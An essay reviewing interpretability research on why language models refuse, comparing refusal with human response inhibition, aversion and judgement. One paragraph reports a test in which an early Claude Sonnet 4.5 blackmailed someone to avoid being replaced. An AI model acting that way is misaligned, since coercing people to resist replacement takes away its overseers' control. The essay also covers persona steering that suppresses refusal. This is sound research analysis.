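Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about the unknown Michael Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues used a more interpretable copy of parts of the model to trace the difference, then checked their explanation by changing features in the model itself.

The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens them, while a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, describes declining as the default, which must be inhibited for the model to answer.

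The interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed them in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect.

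The same mechanism may explain some ordinary mistakes. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't co-write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model had learned his name but not which papers he wrote. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

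Here the model declines by default and answers only when there is a reason to, much as a pharmacist hands over a drug only after seeing a prescription. This is nearly the opposite of a brake, which stops something that would otherwise happen. The finding therefore favours an analogy with deciding in advance over one with stopping a prepared action.

There is also some sign of a competing answer. When the model was asked about Batkin, features related to sport pushed it towards naming a sport, but the features for declining outweighed them. A go/no-go comparison needs a competing tendency of this kind, though a tendency to name some sport falls far short of an answer the model has already prepared.

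Safety refusals seem to work in the opposite direction, with features for harm activating the refusal, so it would be a mistake to extend this default to them. The research on Batkin is not evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines all requests by default and has to recognise a request as safe before helping.

The clearest resemblance to stopping occurred when a puzzle led the same model to spell "bomb" and begin an answer. According to Anthropic, features that favour grammatical and consistent text pushed the model to finish its sentence even after it had recognised the request as dangerous. The model refused only after completing that sentence.

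The timing doesn't fit the race model well. In a race, the person stops when the stop process finishes, but here the end of the sentence seems to have determined when the language model stopped. If that is generally true, moving the sign of danger a few words earlier in the same sentence should have little effect on where the language model stops. This is only one case, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

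### Refusal and persona

The base model Pythia 12B refused far more often when its prompt described a polite assistant, so refusal may be a trait of the character the model plays rather than of the network itself. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports a similar dependence in two chat models. Shifting the persona towards compliance reduced refusal, almost completely in one model. The persona direction was not simply the reverse of the refusal direction, and its effect on refusal appeared in the later layers.

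Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but doesn't express it. They infer this from the layers at which they could restore refusal, without directly measuring whether the refusal signal had formed as usual. Many replies under the altered persona were incoherent, so a lower refusal rate didn't always mean the model was helping.

If Zhong and Li are right, refusal depends on the role the model is playing and is not a self-contained brake. A better comparison is an employee who objects to a request but complies because the job seems to require it. Alternatively, the model could be evaluating the request as usual, with the persona determining whether that evaluation leads to a refusal.

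We would equally expect refusal to depend on persona if the model were extrapolating from text. In stories and conversations, some characters refuse and others do as they are told, so a network that predicts what a character will write needs to represent the difference. The experiment can't distinguish this from following a role as an employee does.

### Aversion

People also refuse requests because they find them repugnant. If models have anything comparable, a negative reaction to a request should make them less willing to comply. The best evidence on this comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

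For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote short stories about characters who felt it. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, a method much like the one for finding refusal directions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction for each emotion, such as "angry" or "blissful".

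They then had the model choose between every possible pair of 64 activities, with each pair shown in both orders. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. The activity "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to rank high, with a correlation of .71, and those that activated "hostile" tended to rank low, with a correlation of −.74.

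To test whether the emotion directions affected these choices, the researchers strengthened one direction at a time while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that leads its rival by d points is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

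If two activities start out level and one gains 212 points, the model will choose it about 77% of the time. If it loses 303 points instead, the model will choose it about 15% of the time. Across the 35 emotions tested this way, those that correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also tended to shift them most.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a case closer to refusal. Someone asked the model for help increasing engagement among young, lower-income users who were spending heavily. The "angry" direction was active throughout the model's reasoning, which identified the request as harmful.

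These results are stronger evidence for aversion than any experiment on refusal directions. A representation associated with a negative emotion made the model less inclined towards an activity, which is part of what aversion does in people. A rule that lists forbidden activities wouldn't explain why the "blissful" and "hostile" representations shift the whole ranking.

However, the experiment measured preferences between pairs of activities and did not count refusals. A model could rank fraud near the bottom and still refuse to help with it for some other reason. Steering might also change how the model understands an activity. For example, the "hostile" direction could make being trusted with something important seem threatening, and therefore less appealing. The preference would then follow from a different assessment of the activity, as the comparison with judgement predicts.

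The example of the "angry" direction is weaker evidence. It shows that the direction was active but not that it affected the reply. Concluding from this activity that the model was angry would be a reverse inference. The researchers derived the direction from stories about fictional characters, and such directions also respond to the emotions of other people in a text, so the model may have been representing how a decent person would react to the request. Anthropic reports that the emotion directions come from pretraining and that later training affects when they are active, which is compatible with the model extrapolating from text.

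Another result is closer to restraint. In a test where an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, weakening the "nervous" direction made blackmail more common. Anthropic compares this to a loss of hesitation. If the comparison holds, something like nervousness can keep the model from acting, but no one had asked the model to blackmail anyone, so it had no request to decline.

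Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", a disputed term, and say the patterns don't imply any subjective experience. They also found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, though the model can look back to recover what came before. A person who finds fraud repugnant still does when nobody is asking for help with it, but the evidence in the model is only of a reaction while it processes the request.

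## Maps that name model parts after cognitive functions

Sofroniew and colleagues named directions in a model after emotions. Other researchers have divided whole models into parts and named each part after a mental function, much as neuroscientists divide the cortex into areas. The main example for refusal is *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (July 2026), whose parts include "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Privacy and Refusal Engine". If such names are accurate, they help show which human act refusal resembles. A part that evaluates requests morally would support comparing refusal to judgement, while one that holds back a reply would make it seem more like a brake.

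### From sparse features to pathologies

The researchers went through 5,683 papers on language models and drew up a list of 45 capabilities, such as ethical reasoning and information retrieval, with datasets that test each one. They ran the datasets through three small models and recorded which sparse features were active as each model read the answers. For Gemma 2 2B, the model they studied most closely, there were 16,384 features at each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in all. They dropped features that were rarely active or that responded to almost everything.

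They then clustered the remaining features by which sentences activated them, with a small penalty for mixing distant layers. They call the clusters parcels, a term neuroscientists use for areas of the cortex, though a parcel in a model has no location and can span several layers.

They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which scored best. Only 40% of that score measured how well the clusters separated. The other 60% came from largely automated ratings of how good and how distinct the parcels' written descriptions were. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best-scoring number was 240. So 270 is a convenient level of detail and shouldn't be read as the number of functions the model has.

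For each parcel, the language model GPT-OSS-20B generated a name, a description and an account of the parcel's role. Its input was a set of keywords, a summary of the datasets involved and up to 50 of the texts on which the parcel was most active.

The researchers linked parcels to capabilities using two equally weighted kinds of evidence. The first was how active a parcel was on the relevant datasets and how much steering it changed the model's answers there. The second was how similar the parcel's description was to the capability's. A parcel called "Legal-Moral Evaluation" will therefore tend to be linked to "Ethical reasoning" partly because GPT-OSS-20B gave it that name.

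The researchers treat four kinds of failure as "pathologies": made-up facts, social bias, sycophancy and refusal failure, which means complying with a harmful request. In the last step, they subtracted each parcel's average activity in bad responses from its average in good ones. A refusal direction is computed in much the same way, but from raw activations instead of parcels.

### The results for refusal

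The researchers compared the model's refusals with its compliant replies on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. The parts labelled "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Privacy and Refusal Engine" were more active when the model refused, while "Illicit Behaviour Processing" and "Concrete Action Processing" were more active when it complied.

They then built a detector that reads the model's activity during a reply and estimates whether the reply is a refusal failure. They report its accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen successful refusal. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Averaged over the AdvBench and JBB-Behaviors benchmarks, the detector scored 0.992 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.990 for Gemma 2 9B.

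These scores are less impressive than they look, because the detector works on finished replies. A refusal and a set of instructions for a crime contain very different words, so the model's activity differs too. The rival methods also didn't use the model's internal activations. They used the probability of the text, the probabilities of the first few output tokens, or how much the replies changed when the prompt changed slightly. For social bias, the researchers did include a plain classifier trained on the activations, without parcels or names. It scored 0.999 on Gemma 2 2B, against 1.000 for NeuroCogMap.

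The steering results are more informative. The researchers strengthened up to three parcels that were more active in refusals and weakened up to three that were more active in compliance. On AdvBench, the share of harmful requests that Gemma 2 2B refused rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. This was a base model, so it had a lot of room to improve. In Llama 3.1 8B, also a base model, the share rose only from 72.4% to 79.8%, and from 23.2% to 30.2% on JBB-Behaviors.

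A model that refused every request would score 100% on AdvBench, so the gain doesn't show that Gemma 2 2B got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues found that steering towards refusal made models refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike, and the same could have happened here.

### The same results with numbered parcels

If the parcels had numbers instead of names, the researchers would still have steered the same ones, because their procedure picks parcels by the difference in activity. The refusal rate would have risen just as much. The detector would have changed slightly, since some of its inputs are capability scores that depend partly on the descriptions. It would still be a sound finding that certain groups of features are more active in refusals than in compliant replies, and that changing a few of them together makes a model refuse more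 often.

The researchers attribute refusal failure to faulty behavioural control rather than to a failure to represent the harm. To support this, they used a prompt to sort the descriptions of parcels into those about beliefs and those about control, which included inhibition and the regulation of output. Refusals and failures differed more in the control parcels. This claim comes closest to response inhibition, but it also depends most on the names, because the sorting relied on the parcels' descriptions. When the researchers repeated the comparison with capabilities instead of parcels, the difference was not statistically significant.

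The descriptions carry some information about parcel activity. When a language model used them to predict which parcels would be most active on new examples, its predictions correlated with actual activity at .21 in Gemma 2 9B and .27 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with .15 and .17 for the best alternative method. Even the higher correlations leave most of the variation in activity unexplained. Three people also checked 60 of the descriptions against the example texts. This check can catch a description that doesn't fit the texts, but it can't show whether a fitting description is right about what the parcel does.

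"Legal-Moral Evaluation" shows how this could happen. The name describes a process, but GPT-OSS-20B inferred it from texts that would also activate a parcel that only responds to legal and moral language. The researchers averaged the parcel's activity over the reply, and models often give moral or legal reasons when they refuse. A parcel that responds to such language would therefore be more active while the model wrote "that would be illegal", whatever had led it to refuse. "Illicit Behaviour Processing" would also be active while the model wrote instructions for a burglary. Measuring the parcels before the first word of the reply would help to show whether they carry out the processes they are named after or only respond to the language of the reply.

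### Reverse inference

Anyone who sees that "Legal-Moral Evaluation" is active and concludes that the model evaluated the request is making a reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described how common this was in brain imaging. Earlier studies find a brain area active during some process, such as reward. A new study finds the same area active during a different task, and its authors conclude that the task must have been rewarding. The conclusion doesn't follow, because other processes may activate the area too. The activity can still make the process more likely, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

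P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

Suppose a process occurs in 30 of 100 cases, and a part is active in 80% of the cases where the process occurs and 40% of the cases where it doesn't. The part is then active in 24 of the 30 cases with the process and 28 of the 70 without it, so the process occurs in 24 of the 52 cases with activity. Seeing the activity raises the probability of the process from 30% to 46%, but the process is still more likely to be absent than present.

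The 40% figure matters most here, because activity in an area that responds to many things is poor evidence for any one of them. If the part were active in only 5% of the cases without the process, the probability would rise to 87%.

Poldrack tested how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe known for its role in language, indicates that a task involves language. In a database of 3,222 comparisons from imaging experiments, the area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. Starting from a 50% chance that a task involved language, activity in this area would raise the probability to only 69%. Smaller regions were more selective than larger ones, which suggests that a parcel made of many features could be weaker evidence than a well-chosen single feature.

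One of the best-known mistakes of this kind involves detecting conflict between possible responses, a process close to inhibition. Early work found that the anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain, responds to such conflict, and many researchers then took its activity as a sign of conflict. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), later work showed that mental or physical effort activates the same area without any conflict. The problem also affects research on moral judgement. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises the theory that emotion and deliberate reasoning compete in moral decisions, partly because the brain areas cited as evidence for it take part in many other processes.

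"Legal-Moral Evaluation" may not be very selective either. In Gemma 2 2B, it was also somewhat more active when the model gave independent feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions than when it flattered the user. Some of the arguments may have raised moral issues, but mathematical solutions have no obvious connection to law or morality.

Researchers can find out what else activates a parcel more easily in a model than in a brain, because they can record its activity on millions of texts. But the calculation also requires cases in which the process is known to occur, and nobody has an independent way to tell when a language model is evaluating something morally, as opposed to writing about morality. This is less of a problem for brain researchers, who can give people a task that almost certainly requires the process.

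### What steering adds

Steering is better evidence than activity alone that a parcel affects refusal. If a parcel only reflected the moral vocabulary of a refusal and had no effect on the model's later output, strengthening it wouldn't make the model refuse more often. Steering made Gemma 2 2B refuse more often, so at least some of the steered parcels can affect refusal.

Naming a model part after a cognitive function doesn't show what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which is whether changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the job the part performs. In the paper's example, temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The immediate disruption came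 partly from the shock to other circuits, so it overstated what the region contributes. Language models can also compensate for a disabled part, by an amount that varies with the input.

The increase in refusals is consistent with several roles for the "Legal-Moral Evaluation" parcel. The parcel might assess the request, or it might make moral vocabulary more likely, which would make a refusal the natural continuation. Strengthening it might also happen to push the activations along a refusal direction that later layers respond to. The researchers changed several parcels at once, so the increase may not depend on this one.

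Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part is supposed to do, then predicting what should and should not change when researchers disturb it. If the parcel evaluates conduct, weakening it should also alter the model's judgments of characters in a story, where nobody has made a request, but should have little effect on refusals caused by missing information.

Sparse features are also only one way to divide up a model's activity. Hu and colleagues note that retraining the feature-extracting network can produce different individual features, although together they may cover much the same space. That is a reason to prefer groups of features to single ones. NeuroCogMap's parcels stayed fairly stable when the researchers varied the clustering settings, with an average overlap of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers used the same features each time.

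### Predicting brain activity

Some researchers compare models with people more directly, by testing how well a model's activations predict brain activity. They record the activations as the model processes a story, then fit weights that use them to predict the brain responses of someone who heard the same story. They use these weights to predict responses to a story left out of the fitting, and score the model by the correlation between the predicted and measured responses.

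*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* used recordings from a study in which eight people listened to autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen. The activity of the 270 parcels gave an average correlation of .41 across ten language-related areas. A standard method based on the model's raw activations gave .37, although it used 2,304 numbers. This is good evidence that clustering the features preserves information relevant to the brain's response, but the parcels' names play no part in the calculation, so the result doesn't support them.

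A correlation between a model's activity and a listener's brain activity isn't evidence of a shared function either. Both the model and the listener respond to the story, so their activity can rise and fall together for different reasons. During a frightening passage, for example, a model's features for threatening words might be active at the same time as a brain area that prepares the body to run away, and each would predict the other. Even the rate at which words occurred, which involves no understanding, gave a correlation of .12.

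The recordings are even weaker evidence about refusal, because the listeners had no request to decline. The predictions also used all 270 parcels together, so a high score doesn't mean that the parcels associated with refusal contributed to it. The researchers also predicted the brain activity of ten people making a series of choices in a game to earn rewards. The parcels did slightly better than the best alternative (.355 against .344), but the players were choosing between two options, not declining a request.

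A more striking figure is a correlation of .774 for the frontoparietal control network in the right hemisphere. This network takes part in many tasks that require people to control their attention or actions, so a close match could easily sound like evidence that models and people share a control system. The figure actually compares descriptions:

1. The researchers took each area in the network and wrote a description of it from the psychological terms that published imaging studies associate with it.
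2. They found the three parcels that best predicted the area's activity during the stories and took GPT-OSS-20B's descriptions of them.
3. A text-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, measured how similar the descriptions of every two brain areas were. It did the same for the descriptions of the matching parcels.
4. The correlation between these two sets of similarities was .774.

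If two areas in the network had similar descriptions, the parcels matched to them tended to as well. The brain recordings affected the result only by determining which parcels were matched to which area. The researchers made six such comparisons, covering three networks in each hemisphere. The other five ranged from weak to .473, and only one of them, at .225, was statistically significant. The procedure did not involve stopping, declining or judging a request.

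The researchers say they are comparing functional organisation and do not assume that models and brains are equivalent in location or mechanism. They also warn that "shared task labels do not imply computational equivalence". They give the example of memory, where a person has to store a fact to recall it later, but a language model may only have to look back at the text of the conversation. The warning applies equally to "control" and "refusal".

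*Path to Intelligence* (Ngo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to the experiments on stopping. Patients with electrodes in their brains watched a target and pressed a button when it changed colour, after a delay of either 500 or 1,500 milliseconds. A language model received the same events as text, in a numbered sequence of time steps with words such as "start", "cue" and "button" marking when each event happened. The similarity between the model's activations and the brain recordings was .39, on a scale where 1 means identical activity. The similarity of each to random noise was below .1.

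Random noise is a weak comparison because it isn't timed to the events in the task. The model's text and the patient's screen both marked when those events happened, and any two systems that respond to events at the same moments will resemble each other more than either resembles noise. Ngo and colleagues say they do not claim that models handle such tasks in a human-like way. The task also had no stop signal, so even a perfect match would have concerned preparing and making a response, not withholding one.

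### The study of neural correlates

An earlier paper, *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025), uses the language of neuroscience but no brain data. It opens with impulse control and moral behaviour in people, describing how the amygdala associates harmful acts with negative emotion and how the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, governs decisions and self-control. It then likens its method to behavioural studies that look for neural correlates, the brain activity that accompanies a mental process.

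Hildebrandt and colleagues gave harmful and harmless instructions to six models with at most about three billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. After compressing the activations to a few dimensions, they measured how far apart the two groups were, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best score was −0.44 with linear compression and −0.89 with nonlinear compression. The separation was clearest in the early layers of the Qwen2 models and grew with depth in the larger Llama model. They conclude that refusal is nonlinear and works differently in different model families.

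The study compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, not requests the models refused with requests they answered. It therefore found correlates of harmful instructions, which Zhao and colleagues later showed can differ from correlates of refusal. The better scores for nonlinear methods are also weak evidence that refusal is nonlinear, because these methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together and can make clusters look tighter than they are.

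The comparison with the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex does not affect any of these measurements. To test the comparison, the researchers would have had to look for one part of the model that attaches a negative value to harm and another that uses this value to restrain the reply. They themselves contrast the specialised areas of the human brain with the varied ways in which models separate harmful from harmless instructions.

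### The case for named maps

Named maps are still useful, partly because nobody can read through 426,000 features. With 270 short descriptions, a researcher can compare different failures and notice things they would miss if the parcels were only numbered. For instance, NeuroCogMap's "Country Identification" parcel was more active in correct answers to ordinary factual questions, but more active in wrong answers to questions based on popular misconceptions. Without the name, these results would look contradictory. With it, a researcher might guess that looking up associated facts helps with a plain question but misleads the model when the familiar association is false. That explanation may be wrong, but it is easy to test.

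Maps can also guide interventions by narrowing down which of many thousands of features to change. In the refusal experiments, differences in activity were enough to do this, but names could help researchers anticipate side effects. Someone who plans to weaken "Concrete Action Processing" to prevent harmful compliance might think to check whether the model can still write a recipe.

The most direct evidence that a map can suggest good hypotheses comes from the game with rewards. The NeuroCogMap researchers had GPT-5.2 propose improvements to a standard theory of how people play it. In one condition it saw only people's choices and how well the existing theory fitted them, and in the other it also saw summaries of parcel and capability activity in a language model that was predicting those choices. They scored the resulting theories on new participants with a measure called AIC, which penalises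 extra parameters and is lower for better theories:

| Theory | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | 268.8 | 478.3 |
| Improved using choices alone | 268.7 | 473.5 |
| Improved using choices and the map | 262.5 | 466.0 |

The gains are modest, and the comparison can't show how much of them comes from the names and how much from the activity the names summarise. But the researchers tested the theories on human choices, so the result doesn't depend on whether the parcels' names were right. Poldrack likewise accepts reverse inference as an imperfect way to suggest hypotheses for testing in other experiments.

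Researchers can also use a map to choose between theories of refusal without trusting the names it gives to model parts. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* (2015) describes the neuroscientist Richard Henson's method for comparing two theories, one predicting that two tasks involve the same processes and the other predicting that they differ in at least one. If patterns of activity differ between the tasks, the second theory gains support. For refusal, the tasks could be declining a harmful request and declining a harmless one that the model mistakes for harmful. If over-refusal is a mistaken judgement, the same parcels should be active in both before the reply begins. If it is a reaction to alarming words, the patterns should differ. The prompts would need to match closely in topic and wording, and both theories could still be wrong.

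## Studies of borrowed vocabulary and what it does to measurement

Replacing the names of NeuroCogMap's parcels with numbers is a version of a test that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in 1976. Programmers at the time gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". According to a passage quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a programmer who names a main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

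NeuroCogMap's steering results pass this test, but its claim that refusal failures come from faulty behavioural control does not.

### Later versions of the objection

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) extended the complaint to machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, and gave examples of the bad habits they criticised from their own papers. They call a new technical term a "suggestive definition" when its everyday meaning implies claims that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for techniques and "thought vectors" as a name for part of a model. They don't want to ban all such words, since comparisons with people can be a useful source of ideas. But once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later researchers have to either adopt it or replace it, and both choices confuse readers.

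"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" distinguishes between technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings and existing technical terms used in a new sense. "Deconvolution", for example, meant reversing a convolution until deep learning researchers began using it for a different operation. "Response inhibition" can raise both problems. Using it for every refusal keeps the everyday suggestion of self-restraint but drops the technical requirement that a prepared or habitual action be suppressed.

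In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) are concerned about the use of "rich psychological" terms such as perception, agency and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others). Psychologists have spent decades arguing about what would show that a chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and Shevlin and Halina want AI researchers to meet the same standards of evidence. They do not object to "memory", which has separate histories in psychology and computing, or to "learning", which is broad enough for both fields.

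Shevlin and Halina's example of good practice is ToMnet, a network that passed a standard theory-of-mind test after training only on the behaviour of simple simulated agents. Psychologists would say that ToMnet was predicting behaviour without attributing mental states. Shevlin and Halina consider this important because it shows that a system can pass the test without having a theory of mind. A perfect go/no-go score from a model with no habit to overcome could be informative in the same way.

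"Inhibition" doesn't fit neatly into their scheme. It has a narrow technical meaning, in which one unit lowers the activity of another, and a richer psychological meaning that is easy to confuse with it.

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, point out that the borrowing goes both ways. AI took "attention", "neuron" and "memory" from the sciences of mind and brain, and those sciences took "encoding", "filtering" and "control processes" from computing and information theory. A researcher who describes refusal as a failure of control may therefore be using a word that psychologists borrowed from engineers. If brains and models are described in similar terms because of this borrowing, the similar descriptions are weak evidence that brains and models are themselves similar.

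The most recent and harshest of these critiques, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), introduced the term "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while remaining able to deny that meaning. One of its examples is a well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states that the method elicits reasoning.

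LaCroix and colleagues think researchers can be at fault for a misleading term even if they didn't intend to deceive. It is enough that the misunderstanding was foreseeable and that institutions reward the exciting word. In their view, scare quotes and disclaimers are no excuse. This makes the charge hard to answer, because a cautious researcher's caveat looks much like an evasive one's. NeuroCogMap calls refusal failure a pathology but also warns against equating models with brains, and that warning could be either kind of caveat. A fairer test is whether its conclusions would still follow if its researchers took the warning seriously.

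### Evidence that wording does harm

These critics give arguments for most of the harms they describe, but no measurements. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms are common and becoming more so, which is evidence only of how often researchers use the words. They also argue that the assumptions behind the words may hold research back, for example by leading researchers to test models on benchmarks designed for people.

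There is some evidence that describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument changes how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators (Petersen and Almor, cited in Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). This matters for refusal because "the model failed to control itself" and "the company's safeguard failed" can describe the same event.

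Other evidence is less direct. LaCroix and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. They take this as a sign that companies benefit when the public misunderstands AI, but the research measured knowledge of AI, not the effect of particular words. *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, an article by Emily Bender and Nanna Inie in Tech Policy Press, mentions that people who often have romantic-style conversations with chatbots report more depression. The article presents this as a danger of treating chatbots as people. But lonely or depressed people may be more likely to seek out such conversations, which would produce the same association whatever journalists called the software.

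None of these works tests whether calling refusal "inhibition" changes what researchers measure or conclude. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers would read the same refusal data under one of three headings, "inhibitory control", "policy compliance" or "output G0034", then say what they would infer about the model and what they would test next.

### How a label can spoil a measurement

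Readers can mistake a benchmark's name for evidence of what it measures. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, ask researchers to establish construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. If a developer released a set of harmful prompts as an "inhibitory control benchmark", readers might take the refusal rate as a measure of inhibition, although nobody had shown that the model had a response to inhibit.

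Lipton and Steinhardt cite a similar finding about a dataset of news passages meant to test "reading comprehension". One sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, only 2% required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A model could therefore score well without following the passage as a whole.

One word can also have several meanings. Olteanu and colleagues report that researchers have used "hallucination" for output that is nonsensical, factually wrong, absent from the input or absent from the training data. If a model summarises an article about Paris and correctly adds that the city is on the Seine, which the article didn't mention, the addition is a hallucination under the "absent from the input" definition but not under the "factually wrong" one. Two studies could therefore give the same summary opposite scores. "Refusal" has the same problem when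 a model says no and then helps. "Inhibition" may be worse, because it can mean a suppressed feature, a cancelled action or a slow response.

Words such as "failure" and "pathology" assume a norm. A doctor who calls a heart rhythm pathological has some idea of how a healthy heart works. NeuroCogMap's "pathology" of complying with harmful requests has no comparable basis, especially in a base model, which nobody has trained to refuse. Complying departs from what the model's developers or the public would want, which is a good reason to change the model but doesn't show that any part of it is malfunctioning. "Over-refusal" also assumes a norm, since someone has to decide which requests are harmless.

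The choice of word can also change where the fault seems to lie. LaCroix and colleagues observe that programmers once called unintended behaviour a bug, meaning a mistake in the logic or specification, whereas people now speak of a "misaligned" system. The developer has to fix a bug, but a pathology sounds like a condition of the model itself.

Comparing a model with people can mean adopting a human scale and its assumptions. Lipton and Steinhardt object to a claim of "dermatologist-level" skin cancer classification because the classifier worked on images much like those it was trained on, while dermatologists must cope with changing and unfamiliar circumstances. Interpreting a go/no-go score also requires an assumption, that the subject has a habit to overcome. If a model has no such habit, a human-like error rate doesn't mean that it is about as impulsive as a person.

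### A worked example

Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% and 5%. A report that equates refusal with inhibitory control would rank A higher.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates discrimination from bias, which a refusal rate combines. The theory assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for harmless requests and another, centred higher, for harmful ones. In the simplest version, the two curves have the same width. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

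Write H for the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F for the share of harmless ones, and z for the function that converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve (z of 50% is 0, and z of 95% is about 1.645). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For model A, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d′ is 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17 and c is −½ × 1.121 = −0.56. For model B, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.49 and c is +0.40.

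| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless requests refused | 30% | 5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.17 | 2.49 |
| Bias (c) | −0.56 | +0.40 |

A negative c means the model is biased towards refusing, and a positive c means it is biased against refusing. Model A refuses more because its threshold is lower, but it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If A's developers raised its threshold until it refused only 5% of harmless requests, it would refuse 70% of harmful ones, compared with B's 80%. If B's developers lowered its threshold until it refused 30% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 97.5% of harmful ones, more than A does.

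Calling model A's higher refusal rate "better inhibitory control" is therefore misleading, because "control" normally implies holding back at the right times, and A is worse at that. A does have inhibition if the word just means a readiness to hold back.

The same calculation works for GPT-6 Astra's results in DMAIC-Bench, the factory quality-control benchmark, with stops in place of refusals. Explicit permission to stop raised the agent's d′ from 0.18 to 1.25 and moved c from +0.83 to −0.18. A count of stops alone would not separate these two changes.

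If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ depends partly on where the threshold is. It also depends on which harmless prompts the researcher picks. With 100 prompts of each kind, the gap between A and B could easily be due to chance, and it would take about 500 of each for the gap to be statistically significant. A high d′ also does not show how a model tells requests apart, since a model that reacted to alarming words would do well on any test where only the harmful requests contained them.

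### The case for borrowed words

People often use functional definitions without confusion. In *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust gives the example of a laptop's memory. Human memory can involve an inner experience, but nobody thinks a laptop has one when it retrieves a photograph. "Memory" here means only the capacity to store information for later use. Rust reads Anthropic's claims about Claude's emotions in the same way. Rust adds that a different word would probably prevent some confusion, but that better options are hard to find.

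Researchers could define inhibition functionally too, but the definition would have to be narrow to be useful. If inhibition were any process that makes a response less likely than it would otherwise be, almost any cause of refusal would qualify, including every refusal direction. A narrower definition could, for instance, require that the process cancel a prepared response.

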